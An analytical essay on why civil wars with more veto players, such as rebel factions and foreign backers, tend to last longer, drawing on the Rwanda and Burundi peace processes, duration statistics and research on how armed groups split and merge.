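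The two armies reached a full agreement less than three years after the war began and only about thirteen months after the Arusha talks opened. Cunningham (2011), in *The effects of veto players on conflict severity, genocide, and the duration*, attributes this partly to information, because the combatants could tell from their performance on the battlefield how much they needed to concede or could reasonably demand. The government was fighting only one opponent, so it could not blame its losses of February 1993 on a second war.

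### Burundi: a decade of partial agreements

In Burundi the roles were reversed, and mainly Hutu rebels fought an army dominated by Tutsi officers. Cunningham dates the war from 1991, but it became a national catastrophe in October 1993, when Tutsi soldiers assassinated President Melchior Ndadaye. His mainly Hutu party, Frodebu, had won the election that June. The conflict that followed killed some 300,000 people, according to the chronology in Piombo (2010), in *Understanding and Responding to Conflict in Africa*.

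Frodebu tried to govern jointly with Uprona, the mainly Tutsi party that had held power before. After a power-sharing deal in 1994, its opponents within Frodebu broke away and formed the CNDD, which took up arms. Palipehutu, an older Hutu movement founded by refugees in Tanzania, was also fighting.

In 1996 Julius Nyerere, a former president of Tanzania, convened talks between only two parties, Frodebu and Uprona. The talks soon collapsed. The fighting had not stopped, Frodebu would not condemn the rebels' attacks, and Uprona rejected Nyerere's proposal that the government negotiate with the armed groups. In July Pierre Buyoya of Uprona seized power in a coup, and neighbouring states imposed sanctions. Substantive talks began only in June 1998, nearly five years after the assassination.

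Nineteen delegations took part, seventeen of them from political parties. Just before the talks, the CNDD and Palipehutu had each split into a political and a military wing, and each wing claimed to be the real movement. Nyerere told them to reconcile or to choose between their old and new leaders. When they could not, he seated the old leaders, who no longer controlled the armed wings. He also refused to admit anyone still at war, which excluded the two rebel armies most able to keep the war going, the breakaway CNDD-FDD and Palipehutu-FNL (FNL).

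Progress was slow even among those present. The committee on peace and security spent three weeks arguing about its own agenda, and the committee on the nature of the conflict could not agree on a definition of genocide.

After Nyerere died in October 1999, Nelson Mandela took over and invited both armed groups. The CNDD-FDD attended some of the talks and then withdrew, and the FNL's leaders never came. According to Piombo, both would have joined from a weak position after others had set the agenda. Frodebu opposed letting them in without a ceasefire because they threatened its place as the leading Hutu party. Mandela set a date for the signing ceremony and arranged for President Clinton to attend, so that missing the deadline would be a public embarrassment. The pressure got 19 parties to sign the Arusha Accord in August and September 2000, but only three of its protocols were complete,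 and it had no concrete plan for the army because the main rebel forces were absent. Violence increased sharply over the next four months.

| Date | Agreement | Who fought on |
|---|---|---|
| August–September 2000 | Arusha Accord among 19 parties | CNDD-FDD and FNL |
| November 2003 | Terms for the CNDD-FDD's entry into government and army | FNL, and a CNDD-FDD splinter group until 2005 |
| September 2006 | First ceasefire with the FNL | FNL, intermittently |
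| May 2008 | New ceasefire with the FNL | No major group; the FNL disarmed in April 2009 |

The CNDD-FDD split again in October 2001, and the new splinter group soon became stronger than the FNL. A ceasefire with the main group in December 2002 lasted about a month. Talks in Pretoria in October and November 2003 produced detailed terms, including four ministries, a vice-presidency, temporary immunity from prosecution and a place in a new national army. In the 2005 elections the CNDD-FDD won 64 of the 118 seats in the National Assembly, and its leader, Pierre Nkurunziza, became president.

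The FNL was now alone and had split into three by 2003. The CNDD-FDD, which had fought the army for years, helped it fight the FNL. The FNL wanted an open discussion of past massacres. It also wanted to rebuild the security forces and reduce the share of Tutsi in them, but former CNDD-FDD rebels had by then taken jobs in those forces and stood to lose them. The 2006 ceasefire contained no formula for integrating FNL fighters and put off the group's other demands. International Crisis Group's *Burundi* (2007) still called for a genuine peace agreement. Another round of fighting in April and May 2008 killed at least 100 people before the FNL signed again.

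### The causes of Burundi's delay

Cunningham concludes that incentives to hold out, poor information and shifting alliances made peace much harder to negotiate in Burundi. Shifting alliances are the easiest of the three to see in the history, as the CNDD-FDD went from the army's main enemy to its partner against another rebel group. There are also signs of poor information. Piombo records that negotiators often described the FNL as "a small problem", and it then fought on for years. The rise of a splinter group within months of its formation would also have made anyone's estimates out of date. However, negotiators could also underrate a stubborn group in a war with two sides.

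In Burundi, holding out seems to have helped an armed group only while the other parties still needed its signature. The CNDD-FDD signed three years after Frodebu and got much better terms than it could have had by joining in 2000. It also campaigned on its refusal to accept the Arusha Accord, and it beat Frodebu at the polls. The FNL signed last and got very little. By 2006 Burundi had an elected government and a merged army, so the others no longer had much need for the FNL's signature.

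The FNL kept fighting anyway, which suggests that it was not just holding out for a better deal. Its objections to the army and to the treatment of past killings were long-standing and look sincere. Some of the delay also began when Nyerere excluded the armed wings from the talks in 1998, so holding out does not explain all of it.

Piombo puts much of the blame on the mediators, who pushed for signatures by a deadline and postponed the questions that mattered most to the rebels. This explanation only partly conflicts with Cunningham's, because a mediator between two armies cannot leave one out and still hold peace talks, whereas in Burundi there were always enough other parties to continue. Piombo also notes that the parties had to renegotiate the balance between Hutu and Tutsi, and between former officials and former rebels, each time another armed group joined. Each new entrant needed posts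 that earlier signers had already taken. Having many parties sign one after another therefore adds rounds of negotiation, even if none of them delays on purpose.

Other differences between the two countries could also have affected how long the talks took. Cunningham (2011), in *Designing peace processes in multi-party civil wars*, acknowledges that in both wars outside powers had substantial influence over who took part, what was on the agenda and how firmly anyone would enforce the result. Two cases are too few to show how many of Burundi's extra years were due to the number of armed groups and how many to a coup, sanctions or a mediator's decision.

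Rwanda's agreement is also an awkward benchmark because it never brought peace. Extremists who opposed it carried out the genocide of 1994, and the war ended that July when the RPF won. Cunningham's claim that the agreement "could have ended the conflict" is about how fast two armies can agree on terms, and it is fair evidence for that. But the negotiators may have been quick partly because they did not need the consent of the extremists who later destroyed the deal.

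If the hardliners in the army and the militias were strong enough to restart the war, Rwanda had a third veto player, and its agreement, like Burundi's of 2000, left out armed opponents who could wreck it. Cunningham examines veto players who were not combatants in a separate part of the comparison. Such veto players are much easier to recognise after 1994 than they would have been in August 1993, when Rwanda appeared to have settled its war and Burundi had just held a free election.

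## Evidence that wars with more veto players last longer

Researchers have also compared hundreds of civil wars, not just pairs of countries such as Rwanda and Burundi. They generally find that wars with more parties last longer. It is less clear how much longer they last, and how much of the difference the extra parties cause.

### Measuring how long wars last

The average length of civil wars is hard to measure because some have not finished. Fearon (2004), in *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, listed 128 civil wars fought between 1945 and 1999, of which 25 were still going on when the data ended. Treating those 25 as if they had ended then gives a median length of 5.5 years and a mean of 8.8, which are both underestimates. Leaving them out would be worse, because they include the six longest wars on the list. Fearon fitted a curve that assumes only that each unfinished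 war lasted at least as long as it had so far, and this raised the estimated median to 7.1 years and the mean to 11.1.

Most studies estimate a hazard rate, the chance that an ongoing war ends in the next period. Suppose 100 wars begin and 20 of them end within a year, so the hazard rate for the first year is 20 per cent. If 8 of the remaining 80 end in the second year, the rate for that year is 10 per cent. Studies can also include unfinished wars, since each year such a war continued is a year in which it could have ended and did not. If the hazard rate stayed at 10 per cent a year, wars would last ten years on average, and at 5 per cent they would last twenty.

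Researchers often use the Cox model, which multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor that depends on the characteristics of the war:

*h*(*t*) = *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) × exp(*b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …).

Here *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) is the baseline rate at which wars of age *t* end, each *x* is a characteristic of the war, and each *b* measures how strongly that characteristic is associated with wars ending. If *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1 for wars with several rebel groups and 0 for the rest, a *b*<sub>1</sub> of −0.69 gives a factor of 0.5, so wars with several groups end at half the rate of the others. The model compares wars of the same age, so researchers don't have to assume that wars become easier or harder to end over time.

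### Cunningham's results

For his 2006 article, Cunningham collected monthly data on every party to each civil war that began after the Second World War. The parties include governments, original rebel groups, splinter groups (armed groups that broke away from another) and outside states. Monthly records matter because the number of parties can change during a war. If a second rebel group joins in the sixth year, the first five years count as evidence about a war with one rebel group.

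According to Knowt's notes on the article, Cunningham used a logit model, which in this case estimates the chance *q* that a war ends in a given month:

ln( *q* / (1 − *q*) ) = *a* + *b* × (number of veto players) + other terms.

A negative *b* means that wars with more veto players are less likely to end in a given month. Cunningham reports that the number of veto players correlates strongly with the length of the war.

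In his 2011 book, Cunningham found that a civil war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as one with two. This ratio depends heavily on the number of years chosen. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of wars with two veto players and 40 per cent of wars with four last thirteen years, and that the yearly chance of a war ending is constant within each group. Wars with four veto players would then be about 1.7 times as likely as wars with two to last five years.

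| Length of war | Share of wars with two veto players that last this long | Share with four | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 41% | 70% | 1.7 |
| 13 years | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| 20 years | 3% | 24% | 8.4 |

Every row comes from the same two hazard rates, about 16 and 7 per cent a year, which would give average lengths of roughly six and fourteen years. The wars with four veto players are much longer, but not four times as long.

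Cunningham also found that wars with more veto players are deadlier, more likely to involve genocide or politicide (mass killing of people for their politics), and followed by a shorter peace. Many of the extra deaths may occur simply because these wars last longer. According to Knowt's notes, wars shorter than two years average 3,000 battle deaths and longer ones average 44,000, with 189 more deaths for each additional month. At that rate, eight more years of war would add about 18,000 deaths even if the fighting did not intensify.

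Rwanda, where the war had two combatants, is an obvious exception to the result on genocide. The shorter peace fits Cunningham's theory, since an agreement that barely satisfies several parties can collapse when circumstances change for one of them. But peace could also be shorter because the government is too weak to stop any rebellion from restarting.

### Several groups or one long-lasting group

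A war with several rebel groups could last longer even if the groups had no effect on one another, because it ends only when the last group stops fighting. Suppose each group has a 10 per cent chance of still fighting after thirteen years, whatever the others do. Then 10 per cent of wars with one rebel group would last that long, compared with 27 per cent of wars with three. With the government included, these are two-party and four-party wars, so chance alone would account for much of a fourfold difference between them.

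The problem remains with monthly data. If three rebel groups are active in a given month, the war can end only if all three stop fighting at about the same time, whereas a war with one rebel group can end when that group stops.

Researchers can avoid this problem by timing each group's war with the government separately. Cunningham tested in his 2011 book whether individual groups fight longer in wars with more veto players, and *Testing the effect of veto players on duration* reports that they do. Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan found something similar in *It Takes Two*, which covers 404 pairs of a government and a rebel group in 273 conflicts since 1945. It counts a pair's war as over when those two parties stop fighting, even if the government is still at war with someone else. About three quarters of the conflicts had only one pair, while Chad's had 13.

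They found that a pair stopped fighting at a rate about 32 per cent lower when the conflict had more than one pair, with a margin of error from about 12 to 47 per cent. If a group would otherwise have a 10 per cent chance of fighting for thirteen years, a 32 per cent lower rate of stopping would raise that chance to about 21 per cent. With three such groups, the chance that at least one was still fighting would be about half. The lower rate for each pair is good evidence that the association does not come only from waiting for the last group to stop.

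However, the comparison is cruder than Cunningham's count of veto players. It separates conflicts with one pair from those with more, so two rebel groups count the same as ten. It also includes groups that might be too weak to keep fighting alone.

*It Takes Two* also reports how the fighting ended, which is relevant to why extra groups might prolong it. Excluding coups and colonial wars, it counts 288 endings, of which 24 per cent were formal agreements, 22 per cent government victories and 16 per cent rebel victories. In the other 39 per cent, the fighting mostly faded to fewer than 25 deaths a year without a clear result.

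In these estimates, having several rebel groups does not reduce agreements more than it reduces other endings, although it should if failed bargaining were the main cause of the delay. When there was more than one government-rebel pair, the odds of an agreement, a government victory and a fade-out, relative to the war continuing, were each roughly 40 per cent lower, while the odds of a rebel victory were about 20 per cent higher. None of these four estimates is precise enough to rule out no effect, but the pattern is what one might expect if a government with several enemies had fewer soldiers to send against each.

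The results on strength also complicate Cunningham's prediction that stronger veto players make wars longer. Rebels stronger than the government stopped fighting at about three times the rate of weaker ones, whether through victory or another outcome, but rebels that controlled territory fought for longer. Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan explain this by separating the power to threaten a government from the power to survive its attacks. A group with only the second kind of power can veto a settlement but cannot win the war. Colombia's FARC guerrillas, for example, could not capture major cities, but the army could not drive them out of the remote countryside.

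### Outside states as veto players

In his 2010 article, Cunningham used data on the goals of every foreign intervention in a civil war since the Second World War. He found that wars last substantially longer when a state intervenes with its own agenda. The effect was much larger than that of interventions in general, so he suggests that these interventions may explain the older finding that intervention prolongs wars.

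One reason is that a settlement then needs the outside state's approval as well. Another is that the state usually loses less from the fighting and expects less benefit from a deal. A rebel group that loses the equivalent of 0.1 by fighting would accept a settlement worth up to 0.1 less than it expects from the war, while an outside state that loses only 0.01 would accept at most 0.01 less.

Researchers have to judge what the intervening states wanted, which is the weak point of this evidence. A state that keeps a war going for years will look in hindsight as though it had a separate agenda, but a state that left quickly may have had the same agenda and given up.

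Eastern Congo shows how a state can hold up a settlement between two local parties. allAfrica's *DR Congo Peace Roadmap* (2026) reports that the Congolese government and M23, a rebel group that controls large parts of two eastern provinces, agreed in Geneva in August on a peace roadmap with steps and timelines. The two sides still disagreed about sanctions on M23, the release of detainees and the timing of political reforms.

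Rwanda denies backing M23, though international groups say it is deeply involved in the conflict. On 24 August its president, Paul Kagame, said that Rwanda would protect itself "at any cost" unless someone dealt with the FDLR, an armed group that fights M23 alongside the Congolese army and that Rwanda considers a threat. This condition concerns neither sanctions nor detainees, and Congo and M23 could therefore settle everything between themselves without meeting it. To satisfy Rwanda, Congo might have to act against a group fighting on its side.

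The case also shows why veto players are hard to count. If M23 could not survive without Rwanda, and the FDLR could not survive without the Congolese army, only the two governments would have a veto. If both armed groups could fight on alone and had aims of their own, there would be four veto players. Researchers who agree on every event in the war could therefore still record different numbers of veto players.

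### States on opposite sides

When several states intervene, the side each one backs may matter. Han and Keskin (2025), in *The Dynamics of Competitive Intervention*, counted the pairs of states that backed opposite sides in civil wars between 1975 and 2017. A war in which three states support the government and one supports the rebels has three such pairs. Adding a fourth backer for the government would make four pairs, but adding a second backer for the rebels instead would make six.

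Foreign states intervened in 145 of 187 episodes of civil war, and both sides had foreign support in 66. Han and Keskin found that each pair of states backing opposite sides lowered the hazard rate, the rate at which wars end, by about 10.5 per cent. A pair of states that were already rivals lowered it by 29 per cent. When they also accounted for the total number of intervening states, each additional pair lowered the hazard by roughly 8 percentage points and each additional state by only about 3. Support for one side alone had no clear effect.

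The estimate for each pair cannot apply to the largest interventions. In Afghanistan in 2014, 50 states supported the government and four supported the Taliban, which makes 200 pairs. If every pair cut the hazard by 10.5 per cent, the chance of that war ending would have been practically zero, yet the Taliban won it in 2021. Han and Keskin's main models also leave out the number of rebel groups. Foreign states have more groups they could support when there are more rebel groups, so the number of groups may explain part of the effect attributed to the pairs.

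The kind of support matters too. Peace Science Digest's *External Support and Civil War Termination* summarises a 2017 study by Sawyer, Cunningham and Reed, who found that wars were less than half as likely to end when rebels received money from abroad as when they received other kinds of help. Wars were longer when foreign troops fought for the government but shorter when they fought for the rebels. A state that sends troops to help rebels can block a settlement at least as easily as one that sends money. If wars still end sooner when it sends troops, their help in winning the war must sometimes outweigh the difficulty the state adds to negotiations.

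### Long wars with many parties

The number of parties in a war would correlate with its duration even if extra parties never prolonged wars, because new groups have more time to join a long war. If every war had a 5 per cent chance each year of gaining a new armed group, about 10 per cent of two-year wars would gain at least one, compared with 64 per cent of twenty-year wars. A researcher who counted every group that had ever taken part might therefore wrongly conclude that the extra groups had prolonged the wars.

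Researchers can largely avoid this mistake by using monthly or yearly data and comparing wars of the same age. For example, they can compare a ten-year-old war that currently has three parties with a ten-year-old war that has two, and see which ends sooner. But this method does not help much if parties join because they expect a war to continue. A foreign government may start arming rebels when it sees a stalemate, and a commander may found a new group when no settlement is in sight. In both cases, the war was already likely to continue when the extra party joined.

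The peace process can also change the number of parties. Duursma and Fliervoet (2020) compared how different phases of a peace process affect the splitting of rebel organisations. They note that Seymour and colleagues found a correlation between mediation and splitting among ethnic movements, but that it disappeared once other variables were included. A correlation between the number of parties and the duration of a war could disappear in the same way if researchers had left out an important variable.

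The same underlying conditions may increase both the number of parties and the length of a war. If a government cannot police its own mountains, more groups will take up arms because rebellion is safer there, and each will be harder to defeat for the same reason. Persuading one group to sign a peace agreement would then do little to shorten the war, because another could form in the same mountains.

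Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan tried to account for such conditions by controlling for national income, population, democracy, ethnic diversity, whether the war was a coup attempt, and the rebels' strength and control of territory. Having several pairs was still associated with longer wars. This makes it less likely that such conditions explain the whole association, but they still could, because income is a poor measure of how well a government controls its territory. Cunningham and his colleagues note that some scholars read low income as a sign of a weak state, and others as a sign that people have little to lose by fighting.

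### Fearon's five factors

We can look for common causes directly by checking what else long wars share. Fearon sorted his 128 wars by length and identified five features that seemed to matter. The table gives his estimated median length for a war with only the feature named.

| Kind of war | Number of wars | Estimated median length |
|---|---|---|
| Began with a coup or popular revolution | 22 | 2.5 years |
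| In Eastern Europe or the former Soviet Union | 13 | 2.5 years |
| In a colony or other territory cut off from the capital | 22 | 5.3 years |
| "Sons of the soil" war | 21 | 23.9 years |
| Rebels funded by contraband | 17 | 19.8 years |
| None of these features | 47 | 7.7 years |

In a "sons of the soil" war, an ethnic minority in an outlying region fights settlers from the dominant group, or a state that takes the region's fuel or minerals. Contraband includes opium, diamonds and cocaine. Some wars have more than one feature. The estimate for colonies and other separated territories is too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

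The gap between the shortest and longest kinds of war is larger than the one in the illustration of Cunningham's result. But Fearon probably overstates it, because he chose the features by looking at the same wars he then used to measure the gap. He acknowledges that he should have set aside a third or half of the wars for a separate test. Cunningham started with a theory that predicted which wars would be long, so his result is less prone to this problem.

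In Fearon's data, wars lasted longer in more ethnically diverse countries. A war in a country of median diversity lasted about 47 per cent longer than one in a country near the bottom of the range. After Fearon accounted for his five features, the difference fell to 29 per cent and was no longer statistically significant, mainly because less diverse countries, especially in Latin America, had more of the short wars that begin with coups.

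Coups could inflate the effect of extra veto players in the same way, since a coup attempt is usually a quick fight between two sides. But *It Takes Two* controls for coups, and the effect of having several pairs remains. It does not control for contraband or "sons of the soil" conflicts, which are more serious alternative explanations because they are associated with very long wars.

Some wars fit several explanations at once. Fearon lists the Muslim rebellion in the southern Philippines as a "sons of the soil" war that had lasted 33 years by 2000. Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan use the same war to illustrate a conflict with three rebel groups, two of which kept fighting after the third signed an agreement in 1996. In Angola, diamond money and the involvement of several foreign states could both have prolonged the war. There are only 21 "sons of the soil" wars and 17 funded by contraband,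 so it is hard to separate the effects of these features statistically from the effect of extra parties. The features may also prolong wars partly by increasing the number of parties, for example if diamond money makes a small group strong enough to fight alone.

### Wars that end without a bargain

Long wars can also happen with just two parties. In a draft paper, Fearon and Laitin (2008), in *Civil war termination*, describe a government and a rebel group that know each other's strength but cannot make power-sharing last. Both expect that one of them will soon seize full control and then kill or imprison the other's leaders. Fighting on is also dangerous, but it postpones that outcome. When the rebels are strong enough to prefer fighting to getting nothing, and the winner would find it worthwhile to eliminate the loser, both sides attempt power-sharing only if

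2*c* ≥ *pd* + *k*(1 − *pδ*).

Each side loses *c* in every period of war, and each period ends in stalemate with probability *p*. An eliminated side suffers harm *d* per period, and eliminating a rival involves a loss of *k*. The parties weight the next period by *δ* relative to the present one.

Suppose that a side loses almost nothing by eliminating its rival, that each year of fighting has a 90% chance of ending in stalemate, and that being eliminated is as bad as losing 1 unit a year. Power-sharing is then worth attempting only if the two sides together lose at least 0.9 units a year by fighting. If each loses 0.2, they fight on for an expected 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 years. A war can therefore last this long without a third party, hidden information or anyone holding out.

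In this model the war ends when something breaks the stalemate. Fearon and Laitin read accounts of 30 randomly chosen civil wars and found that the start or end of foreign support for one side commonly broke it. They found some evidence that changes of leadership did too. Among all 119 finished conflicts on their list, power-sharing was quite rare after wars for control of the central government. Rebels took power in about a quarter of those wars, and governments defeated the rebels more than twice as often.

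If many wars end because one side wins, the size of the settlement range cannot alone determine how long they last. Extra veto players might still prolong wars by making victory harder, since a side that defeats one opponent still faces another. A foreign backer's departure is ambiguous evidence because it may both remove a veto player and weaken one of the remaining parties. A backer's arrival is easier to interpret. If new foreign support for one side ends a war, the backer has shortened it, despite briefly adding a party able to block a deal.

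This fits reasonably well with Han and Keskin's finding that the clear delays occur when outside states back opposite sides. If one state tips the balance by joining a side, another can restore the stalemate by joining the other. This is only a tendency, since both sides had foreign backers in the Republic of the Congo, the smaller neighbour of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in 1997, and that war ended in less than a year.

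### Checks on the finding

The results may depend on how researchers decide where one war ends and another begins. Fearon counts a new war when a main party drops out and the fighting continues, so he splits Afghanistan's war at the fall of the Soviet-backed government. He also counts separate wars when rebel groups with different aims fight on different fronts without much coordination. Both rules split some long wars with many parties into shorter wars with fewer parties. Counting the same fighting as one war would strengthen the link between the number of parties and duration.

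Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl (2019), in *Sovereignty Rupture as a Central Concept in Quantitative Measures of Civil War*, warn that results in this field are sensitive to small changes in how researchers code civil wars. The finding that wars with more parties last longer is somewhat less vulnerable to this problem because it appears both in whole wars and in separate government-rebel pairs. But Cunningham is an author of both the original work and *It Takes Two*, so the later study is a less independent check than one by a different team would be.

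Recent work tends to build on the finding. DeRouen and Olson Lounsbery (2023) accept that wars with several rebel factions last longer, then ask when governments settle with groups one at a time. Han and Keskin's paper is a new test of the theory. Its results support the part about outside states, but it does not measure whether additional rebel groups have the same effect.

FORRT's *Rebel Interdependencies and Civil War Outcomes* records a failed 2020 attempt to reproduce a related study, Akcinaroglu's 2012 analysis of how links between rebel groups affect the way wars end. The data file lacked the variable for the number of rebels, so the attempt neither confirmed nor refuted the original result.

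On this evidence, the association between more parties and longer wars is fairly secure, and part of it is probably causal. The best evidence for this is the comparison of government-rebel pairs, which avoids the problem of waiting for the last group and controls for several common causes. The fourfold figure is a less reliable guide to what would happen if one veto player left a war. A better estimate would come from wars that a party left for reasons unrelated to the fighting, such as a foreign backer running out of money at home. Researchers could check whether the remaining parties settled sooner than parties in similar wars that nobody left. They would still have to separate the effect of having one fewer party from the effect of weakening the side it had supported.

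## How armed groups split and merge during a war

The number of veto players can change several times before a war ends. *A Plague of Initials* (Bakke, Cunningham and Seymour 2012) cites a study that found that armed groups split in almost half of all civil wars since 1989. Groups also merge, destroy one another or disband. Researchers disagree about whether splits make peace harder, and the answer seems to depend on what each resulting group can do by itself.

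### Why groups split

An armed group holds together as long as its commanders expect more from staying than from leaving. Suppose a rebel group expects to win 0.4 of what is in dispute and has promised a quarter of that, or 0.1, to a commander who brings a quarter of its fighters. He could get only 0.06 on his own, so he stays. If defeats halve what the group expects, his share falls to 0.05 and he does better by leaving. He would also leave if a new leader cut his portion from a quarter to a tenth, or if a foreign sponsor offered support that added 0.05 to what he could get on his own.

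The political scientist Kathleen Cunningham, who is not the David Cunningham of the veto player studies, reviews why armed groups split in *Understanding fragmentation in conflict and its impact on prospects for peace* (2016). Losses fall unevenly on a group's members, who then disagree about how to limit them. Rivalry between leaders also often comes before a lasting split. In 1999, for example, the Rally for Congolese Democracy, a rebel group, elected a new leader after a leadership dispute, and part of the group then broke away. Sponsors abroad can now send money without meeting the people they support, which helps small organisations survive. Cunningham thinks outside support contributed greatly to dividing Syria's opposition.

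Kathleen Cunningham expects government violence to split armed groups that already have deep internal disagreements and to unite those that don't. *One for All* links splits to state violence against a group's supposed civilian supporters. It counts at least ninety campaigns of mass killing by states between 1955 and 2005, which means many groups have faced this kind of pressure.

Armed groups also often split over peace talks. In *Fueling Factionalism?*, Duursma and Fliervoet (2020) argue that talks worsen a group's existing divisions. A faction may object to negotiating at all, to the terms its leaders sign, or to the way the parties carry them out. The Sudan People's Liberation Army, for example, lost members who insisted on independence from Sudan.

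Mediators sometimes make it more attractive for commanders to leave an armed group. In Burundi, according to Kathleen Cunningham, mediators' willingness to negotiate with breakaway factions led to further splits. A commander who is one of many in a group can get his own delegation at the talks, and perhaps his own ministry, by leaving it.

### How the number of groups falls

A shared danger can bring rivals together. In occupied Warsaw, Jewish resistance organisations were divided along pre-war party lines. By late 1942 the Germans had deported most of the city's Jews, and the organisations gathered around two main bodies that fought together in the 1943 uprising. But such unity may not outlast the danger. Bakke and colleagues describe how Chechen commanders joined forces against the Russian invasion of December 1994 but were fighting one another by 1997, the year after that war ended.

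The prospect of talks can unite groups as well as divide them. In Guatemala, several rebel groups formed a joint organisation, the URNG, which began negotiating with the government in 1987 and reached a comprehensive agreement in 1996. A joint delegation can offer more because it can promise that all its members will stop fighting. Outside sponsors may insist on unity for the same reason, though some prefer small groups that depend on them.

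Groups also disappear without merging. From 1986 the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka tried to kill the leaders of rival Tamil organisations, and within a few years they had defeated or weakened every rival organisation. Concessions can reduce the number of groups with less violence. Kathleen Cunningham studied what happened to organisations in self-determination movements after governments made limited concessions, such as control over local taxes or schooling in their own language. Many organisations disbanded, and she found no sign that organisations were combining into a stronger opponent.

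### Number, coordination and strength

Researchers can mean different things when they call one side of a war fragmented. Bakke and colleagues study whole movements, meaning all the organisations that claim to act for the same people or cause, and measure three properties separately.

- **Number of organisations.** An organisation counts if it has its own leaders and members, makes demands on behalf of the group it claims to represent, and answers to no higher command. A committee that only coordinates others does not count.
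- **Institutions that link them.** A joint council may include most of the organisations or only a few, and it may be able to punish members who break its rules or merely offer them a place to talk.
- **Distribution of power.** One organisation may dominate, or several may be about equally strong.

The number alone can be misleading. A formula that political scientists use to count parties in parliaments shows how much the distribution of power can matter. If *p* is each organisation's share of the movement's total strength, the effective number of organisations is

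*N* = 1 / (*p*<sub>1</sub>² + *p*<sub>2</sub>² + … + *p*<sub>*n*</sub>²).

Five organisations of equal strength have an effective number of 5. If one has 80 per cent of the strength and the other four have 5 per cent each, the effective number is about 1.5. This measure does not count veto players, because an organisation with 5 per cent of the strength might still be able to hold out in remote mountains, and five equal ones might all be too weak to fight on alone.

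Institutions can make many groups act almost like one. When fighting began in Nagorno-Karabakh in 1988, the Armenian side had as many as fifty paramilitary groups. In late 1992 a State Defence Committee took over and absorbed them into a regular army. Azerbaijan's governments never managed to organise their own militias in this way, and Bakke and colleagues think the difference explains much of the Armenian victory by 1994.

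Bakke and colleagues predict that organisations from the same movement are most likely to fight each other when they are numerous, about equally strong and without common institutions. A dominant organisation can deter challengers, and a common institution can settle disputes peacefully. The Tamil case fits, since violence between Tamil groups fell once the Tigers had defeated their rivals and rose again after Karuna's split dispersed the Tigers' power. But Bakke and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate the idea, not to test it. They also suggest using the results of battles and elections to judge which groups were powerful, which risks assuming what a test should establish.

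Longoni's dissertation, *How civil conflicts end* (2021), tests related measures on conflicts from 1989 to 2017. He distinguishes an armed opposition's fragmentation, the competition within it, and the distribution of power among its groups, and finds that all three affect how conflicts end. His theory includes the rebels' fighting ability and the government's response as well as bargaining problems. That seems right, since Karuna's split also helped the Sri Lankan army defeat the Tigers.

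### Division before a war begins

Most research on veto players looks at wars already under way, when the fighting itself may have caused the splits. Kathleen Cunningham (2013), in *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining*, studied movements seeking self-determination (independence or more control over their own affairs), including those that had not gone to war. She argued that division worsens private information problems, because the government can't easily tell which parts of a movement would fight, and commitment problems, because no leader can promise that the others will keep a deal.

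To test this, she collected yearly data on each movement's internal structure. If a movement had one organisation in 1980 and four in 1990, she could check whether war was more likely in the later years. She found that more divided movements were much more likely to enter a civil war and to be in one in any given year. The first finding is more useful because the division came before the war, so the war cannot have caused it. However, people who expect a war may form armed organisations before it starts.

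Cunningham, Bakke and Seymour (2012), in *Shirts Today, Skins Tomorrow*, counted the competing organisations in self-determination movements between 1960 and 2008. Movements with more organisations had more violence against the state, more fighting between those organisations and more attacks on civilians of their own ethnic group. A new organisation also tended to provoke violence from existing ones. This suggests that an organisation may attack the state because its rivals are doing so and it fears losing recruits and money to them, a motive that has little to do with bargaining with the government.

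Yet divided movements also receive more concessions. *Inside the Politics of Self-Determination*, Kathleen Cunningham's 2014 book, links divisions within a movement to the state's reasons for meeting some of the movement's demands. A small concession may satisfy some organisations and leave the rest weaker. Division could therefore make both war and limited concessions more likely, with the government fighting some organisations while conceding to others.

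### A simulation of splitting armies

The effect of a split is hard to isolate in a real war, because the defeat or quarrel that caused it may also affect the peace talks. Findley and Rudloff (2012) avoided this problem in *Combatant Fragmentation and the Dynamics of Civil Wars* by simulating wars on a computer, where they could change how often parties split and keep everything else the same. *Agents and conflict*, which describes an earlier simulation of civil war, explains that this method is useful because the parties differ from one another, have incomplete information and learn as they go, which is difficult to represent in a few equations.

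The simplest version of Findley and Rudloff's simulation has two parties. Each starts with a random strength and a belief about their relative strength that is wrong by a random amount. The stronger party proposes terms, and the weaker one judges them by its belief about their relative strength. If they don't settle, they fight a battle. The parties revise their beliefs based on both the talks and the battle, and the cycle repeats until they agree or one wins.

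The parties learn less from talks than from battles, because a high demand may signal real strength or be a bluff. Findley and Rudloff represent this by having the weaker party alternate between the two interpretations.

The researchers then let the parties split. Each side becomes a coalition that can contain several parties, and a party divides with a probability they set, up to ten parties in total. Each new party has its own strength and beliefs. Individual parties fight each other, as they often did in Congo, and only those who fight learn from the result. The program also occasionally makes the beliefs of one party, usually one of the strongest, less accurate so that the strong do not win immediately.

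Findley and Rudloff simulated more than a million wars, running each of 1,134 combinations of settings 1,000 times. Splitting did not always make the wars longer, and wars in which parties split often ended in negotiated agreements. Both results are surprising if each split simply adds a veto player.

A split could make a deal possible, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government correctly puts its chance of winning at 0.6, while the rebels put theirs at 0.7 when it is really 0.4. The two estimates add up to 1.3. If war would waste 0.2 of the prize, no division satisfies both sides. Now the rebels split into two equal groups, each with a true chance of 0.2. If each group believes its chance is 0.25, the three estimates add up to 1.1 and a deal becomes possible. But if each believes its chance is 0.35, the total is still 1.3 and no division satisfies all three.

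Splits might help more often than they hurt in this kind of war, because a war that has already lasted a long time probably includes a party with badly mistaken beliefs. A split replaces those beliefs with new ones, which are likely to be better. This can't be the whole explanation, because more frequent splitting had broadly similar effects when Findley and Rudloff made new parties derive their beliefs from the party they had left. Splits might also help by delaying outright victory, which gives the parties more time to reach an agreement.

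The results also depend on who has to sign an agreement. Findley and Rudloff tried several rules, and wars ended relatively quickly when only the strongest party and a majority in each coalition had to agree. In some real wars, that would not be enough to end the fighting. In Darfur, in western Sudan, the government and one part of a divided rebel movement signed a peace agreement in May 2006, but the war continued.

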